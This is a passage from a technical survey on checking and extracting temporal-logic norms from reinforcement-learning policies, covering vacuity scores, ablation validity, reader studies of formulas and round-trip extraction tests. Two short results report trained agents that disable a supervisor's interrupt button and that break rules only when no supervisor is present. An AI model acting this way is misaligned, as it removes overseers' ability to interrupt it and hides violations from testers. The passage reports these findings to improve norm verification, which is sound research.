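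The bound applies only to runs that were not used to choose the formula. Suppose a search considers 1,000 formulas, and the policy violates each in 1 per cent of runs. About 49 of them will have no violations in a sample of 300 runs, so a method that selects formulas with no observed violations will return some false ones.

Norms with a trigger need more runs. If the courier visited the waste room in only 20 of its 300 shifts, the limit for shifts in which the norm applies is 3/20, or 15 per cent.

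The rule of three also requires independent trials with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* points out. If the simulator and the policy are both deterministic, 300 runs from the same starting point are identical. A change in the environment can also change the probability. Suppose the courier enters the ward dirty when a delivery is urgent and at no other time, and one shift in 1,000 has an urgent delivery. A sample of 300 shifts then has a 74 per cent chance of containing no violation. If the hospital opens an emergency department and one shift in five now has an urgent delivery, the violation rate rises to 20 per cent, although the policy is the same and the earlier bound was 1 per cent.

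### Clauses that made no difference

A record with no violations also doesn't show that the norm affected the runs. Lorenzo Bacchiani's *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* provides a way to measure that effect for policies trained on LTLf formulas.

The running example is a version of FrozenLake with a goal, some holes and an optional cell labelled *act*. Entering that cell creates a duty to visit a *reset* cell later:

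F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One passes through *act* and later *reset*, and the other avoids *act*. Both satisfy the formula and earn the same reward, but the first fulfils the duty to reset, while the second never incurs it.

To tell such cases apart, Bacchiani replaces one part of the formula φ with "true" or "false", whichever can only make φ harder to satisfy. Replacing *reset* with "false" turns the last clause into a ban on *act*:

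F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G ¬act

The path that avoids *act* still satisfies this stronger formula, so *reset* made no difference to it. The other path violates the stronger formula, so it needed *reset*. If φ⁺ is the strengthened formula, the conditional vacuity score of a policy π is

V(π) = 1 − Pr(run violates φ⁺ | run satisfies φ)

A score of 0 means the part mattered in every successful run, and a score of 1 means it mattered in none. The score is undefined for a policy that never satisfies φ.

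A high vacuity score may result from the environment rather than the policy. For example, if a wall surrounded the *act* cell, no policy could trigger the duty. Bacchiani therefore computes an environmental floor, the lowest vacuity score that any policy can have while satisfying the formula with at least a chosen probability. Subtracting this floor from the policy's score gives the vacuity that the environment did not force. Another measure, matched-reference excess, compares the policy's score with the average score of other trained policies that have nearly the same satisfaction probability and task reward.

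### Six explanations for the same success rate

Bacchiani trained policies by Q-learning with three kinds of reward. The first was the ordinary task reward. The second, sparse acceptance, paid out at the end of a run only if the run satisfied the formula. The third added intermediate rewards for progress towards satisfying it. The results fall into six categories, or regimes:

| Regime | What it means | Example |
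|---|---|---|
| Matched excess | Equally successful policies differ in whether a clause matters, and the kind of reward affects this | FrozenLake: sparse acceptance made *reset* irrelevant more often than in comparable policies |
| Invariance | The clause has the same role under every kind of reward | Taxi: every policy avoided the condition that would have required a maintenance visit |
| Attenuation | The clause's role varies, but not with the kind of reward | OfficeWorld: all 300 policies succeeded, and each order of collecting coffee and mail went unused in about half |
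| Reward/satisfaction trade-off | The task reward and the formula favour different policies | Safe Interruptibility: with the task reward, 47 of 50 policies pressed a button that stops a supervisor from interrupting them |
| Learnability or stability split | Some kinds of reward seldom produce a policy that satisfies the formula | A 9 × 9 grid: 0 of 28 training runs succeeded with the task reward or sparse acceptance, and 28 of 28 with intermediate rewards |
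| Ablation hazard | Weakening the clause and retraining would not be a valid experiment | Most clauses in 173 published specifications |

In FrozenLake, the environmental floor for *reset* was zero, so the map did not force any policy to avoid the duty. With 50 policies for each kind of reward, the average matched-reference excess was +0.237 for sparse acceptance and −0.165 for intermediate rewards. For the task reward it was −0.073, with a confidence interval that included zero. How a formula is used in training can therefore affect whether a policy ever exercises one of its clauses. This result comes from one small environment, although Bacchiani also checked it with larger and smaller rewards and a second learning algorithm.

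Testing under the wrong conditions can miss violations, as another environment, Absent Supervisor, shows. Its formula requires the agent to reach a goal and, when no supervisor is present, to avoid behaviour that a supervisor would punish. With the task reward or sparse acceptance, all 50 policies satisfied the formula with probability 0.5. They probably broke the rule whenever the supervisor was absent. If so, a tester who recorded 300 runs with the supervisor present would have found no violations.

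All these environments were small enough for exact calculation. For a deep policy, a tester would have to estimate the vacuity score from sampled runs, and the environmental floor would be even harder to estimate.

### Why retraining may show nothing

Bacchiani proves that weakening a clause, training again and comparing the results can fail to show whether the clause influenced a policy. Suppose every run that satisfies a formula φ also satisfies a weaker formula ψ, and some policy satisfies φ with probability 1. Then this policy is optimal for both formulas under sparse acceptance.

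Sparse acceptance gives a fixed reward for each run that satisfies the formula, so the best policies are those most likely to satisfy it. A policy that is certain to satisfy φ is also certain to satisfy ψ, and no policy can do better. The intermediate rewards don't change this, because each is the difference between the values of two successive states. Over a whole run, everything cancels except the first and last values, so the total still depends only on whether the run satisfies the formula.

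For the courier, φ might be "make the delivery and follow the washing norm" and ψ just "make the delivery". A courier that always does both earns the full reward under either formula. If a courier retrained on ψ still washes, the norm may still have mattered in the original training. If it doesn't wash, the difference may come from an arbitrary choice between equally good policies. The theorem would no longer apply if the courier also lost points for delay, because skipping the wash would earn a higher reward once the norm was removed.

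Many weakened formulas are unsuitable for simpler reasons. Bacchiani examined 4,526 parts of 173 published specifications, 149 from the DeepLTL project and 24 from work on reward machines. For 3,482 parts, the altered formula was the same as one produced by altering another part, so a comparison could not isolate either part. Another check flagged 1,297 parts that are necessary for the whole formula, as *goal* is in F goal. Only 631 parts, or 14 per cent, passed all these checks.

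Bacchiani trained FrozenLake agents on two mutually exclusive formulas to show that a valid experiment can detect an effect. One formula required a visit to the *act* cell and the other forbade it, and both allowed the same task reward. All 50 training runs for each formula produced policies that satisfied it. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (a measure of the distance between two distributions) between the places the two groups visited was 0.618, and chance differences between training runs would seldom have produced a value above 0.026. This confirms that the measurement works, but the two formulas required different routes from the start. The experiment does not show whether a particular clause influenced an existing policy.

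### Vacuity in extracted norms

Bacchiani's audit concerns formulas that developers used in training or wrote to check a known task. An extracted formula has usually played no part in training, so there is no clause to remove from the reward. The vacuity score and the environmental floor still apply to extracted formulas, because the score requires only a policy and a formula, and the floor requires only a model of the environment.

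A high score is also more serious for an extracted norm than for one that people wrote. If a hospital writes a washing rule that its robot never triggers, the rule still records what the hospital wants. But the only support for an extracted rule is the policy's behaviour, so a clause that never mattered to that behaviour has no support.

Take a courier that never enters the waste room, because another robot collects the refuse. It satisfies G(waste → (¬ward W wash)) in every run. Replacing *wash* with "false" gives

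G(waste → G ¬ward)

which forbids the ward for the rest of the shift after any visit to the waste room. The courier satisfies this formula too, so the vacuity score for *wash* is 1. It would equally satisfy a rule that required it to play a tune after each visit to the waste room.

If the waste room is locked, the environmental floor is also 1 and no policy could do better. If the room is open, the floor is 0, because another courier could go there, wash and then enter the ward. The courier may have no deliveries in the waste room, so a gap between score and floor doesn't mean that it avoids the room to avoid washing.

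The score also depends on which part of the formula a tester examines. If a courier visits the waste room and then parks for the night, *wash* is irrelevant to that run because the run also satisfies the stronger formula. If 70 of 100 shifts are like this and the courier washes before entering the ward in the other 30, the score for *wash* is 0.7.

Bacchiani advises developers to add tests that force a clause's trigger to occur. In a simulator, a tester could start the courier in the waste room and give it a ward delivery. If it drives straight to the ward, the extracted norm is false. If it washes first in all 300 varied runs, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is at most 1 per cent under those test conditions. The test is informative only if the courier's training included the waste room.

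### Whether people can read the formulas

An extracted norm is useful only if someone can read it and compare it with what the hospital wants. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed 25 papers that claimed their temporal formulas were interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on people.

In one test, 62 adults, some of them familiar with formal methods, each saw 30 starting positions in a game of capture the flag. Each position came with an STL formula that constrained one team's movements, and participants had to decide whether every plan allowed by the formula would win. They could answer "valid", "invalid because no plan fits" or "invalid because some plans lose". They were right 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent expected from guessing.

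Participants usually recognised valid formulas. When a formula allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right, and they were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. This error is especially harmful when reviewing an extracted norm, because a reviewer who tends to approve formulas will miss forbidden behaviour that they allow. Translating the formulas into indented English text or decision trees made no significant difference.

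Siu and four other researchers then ran a follow-up with a simpler question and more practice, reported in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024). They asked 55 people whether a formula would always lead an agent to its objective without passing too close to an opponent. Before answering, people in two groups had to draw three winning routes to call a formula valid or one losing route to call it invalid. For one of these groups, a program also checked that each route satisfied the formula.

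| Group | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No routes required | 62 |
| Routes required, no checking | 66 |
| Routes required and checked | 67 |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, but guessing between the two possible answers would give 50 per cent.

The washing norm has seven symbols, so it may well be easier to judge than the formulas in these two experiments, which had between 17 and 97. Other studies set easier tasks and had better results. Siu and colleagues report that *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) found that people who knew LTL often misunderstood "eventually" and "until", but were generally good at translating formulas into English. A reviewer has to foresee every behaviour that a formula allows, which is harder than restating it.

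Structure may also make formulas easier for reviewers to read. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) splits long LTLf formulas into levels. Participants with a scientific or technical background matched the split formulas to English instructions faster and more accurately than ordinary ones. The analysis excluded people with low scores, so it doesn't show how many reviewers could read either version. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic used an interface to interpret and build LTLf queries about an agent, and scored above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

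Reviewers can also label traces instead of judging formulas. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a learner that asks people for such labels. For example, a nurse could help choose between the washing norm and G(waste → F wash) by judging one run in which the courier goes from the waste room to the ward and washes afterwards. If the nurse calls the run unacceptable, the second formula is too weak to be the hospital's rule. The nurse's answer helps establish what the hospital wants, but the tester still has to check whether the policy does it.

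Short formulas can still be hard to understand, so TLNet's explanations need a test with readers as well as a conciseness score. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes pairing formulas with brief explanations and timeline diagrams. English text did not help in the 2023 experiment, so these aids should also be tested before anyone relies on them.

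### The round trip

The most direct way to test an extraction method is to train a policy on a known norm, give the method only the policy, the environment and the vocabulary, and compare the resulting formula with the original norm.

The 2023 search by Yuasa and colleagues passed this test for three policies, trained on these formulas:

- Capture the flag: F(at enemy flag ∧ ¬opponent at own flag) ∧ G(¬near opponent ∨ in own territory)
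- Parking: F goal ∧ G(¬near other car ∧ ¬near wall)
- Navigation: F goal ∧ G(¬hazard ∧ ¬vase)

None of the three has a trigger followed by a later duty, and none contains a deadline.

Other experiments cover parts of the round trip:

| Study | What the researchers knew in advance | Recurrent network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuasa and colleagues | Formula used to train each policy | No | Recovered all three formulas |
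| Kasenberg and Scheutz | Formula that each demonstrator followed | No | Recovered one of two formulas |
| Fahim and colleagues | Formulas that generated the traces | No policy involved | Recovered no formula in ten tests |
| Koul and colleagues | Smallest correct controller | Yes | Recovered the controller in 11 of 12 settings |
| Papazov and colleagues | Program that the network imitated | Yes | Extracted controllers that behave identically |
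| Carr and colleagues | LTL formula that the policy had to satisfy | Yes | Extracted controllers and checked them against the formula |

Roy and colleagues also started from strategies for known temporal tasks, but their formulas only had to separate good strategies from bad ones, not match the original task.

None of these studies recovers a formula from a recurrent policy trained on a temporal norm. Researchers have tested memory extraction and formula recovery separately, and errors could build up when one step feeds into the next. For example, a learner that works well on clean traces may still return a different formula if the extracted controller splits *dirty* across several nodes or the labelling function misses some washes.

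A developer could test extraction on the courier by training a recurrent policy with a penalty for breaking the washing norm, using camera images that don't show whether the robot is dirty. Before extracting a norm, the developer should check that the policy learned the washing norm. Otherwise, a mismatch between the extracted norm and the washing norm could come from failed training instead of failed extraction.

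Formulas that differ only in wording should count as a match. For example, G(ward → ¬(¬wash S waste)) looks unlike the original norm but means the same, and a program can confirm this by checking that no trace satisfies one formula and violates the other. If such traces exist but are all impossible in the building, the two formulas should still count as a match, since every possible behaviour there satisfies both or violates both.

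A second courier, trained without the penalty, would serve as a control. If it often enters the ward dirty and the method still returns the washing norm for it, the method is wrong.

Recovering a known norm in a round trip would still be easier than extracting an unknown one. The developer who chose the washing norm would know to include *waste*, *wash* and *ward* in the vocabulary and to allow formulas with an "until" inside "always". With an unfamiliar policy, nobody knows in advance which propositions and operators its norms require.
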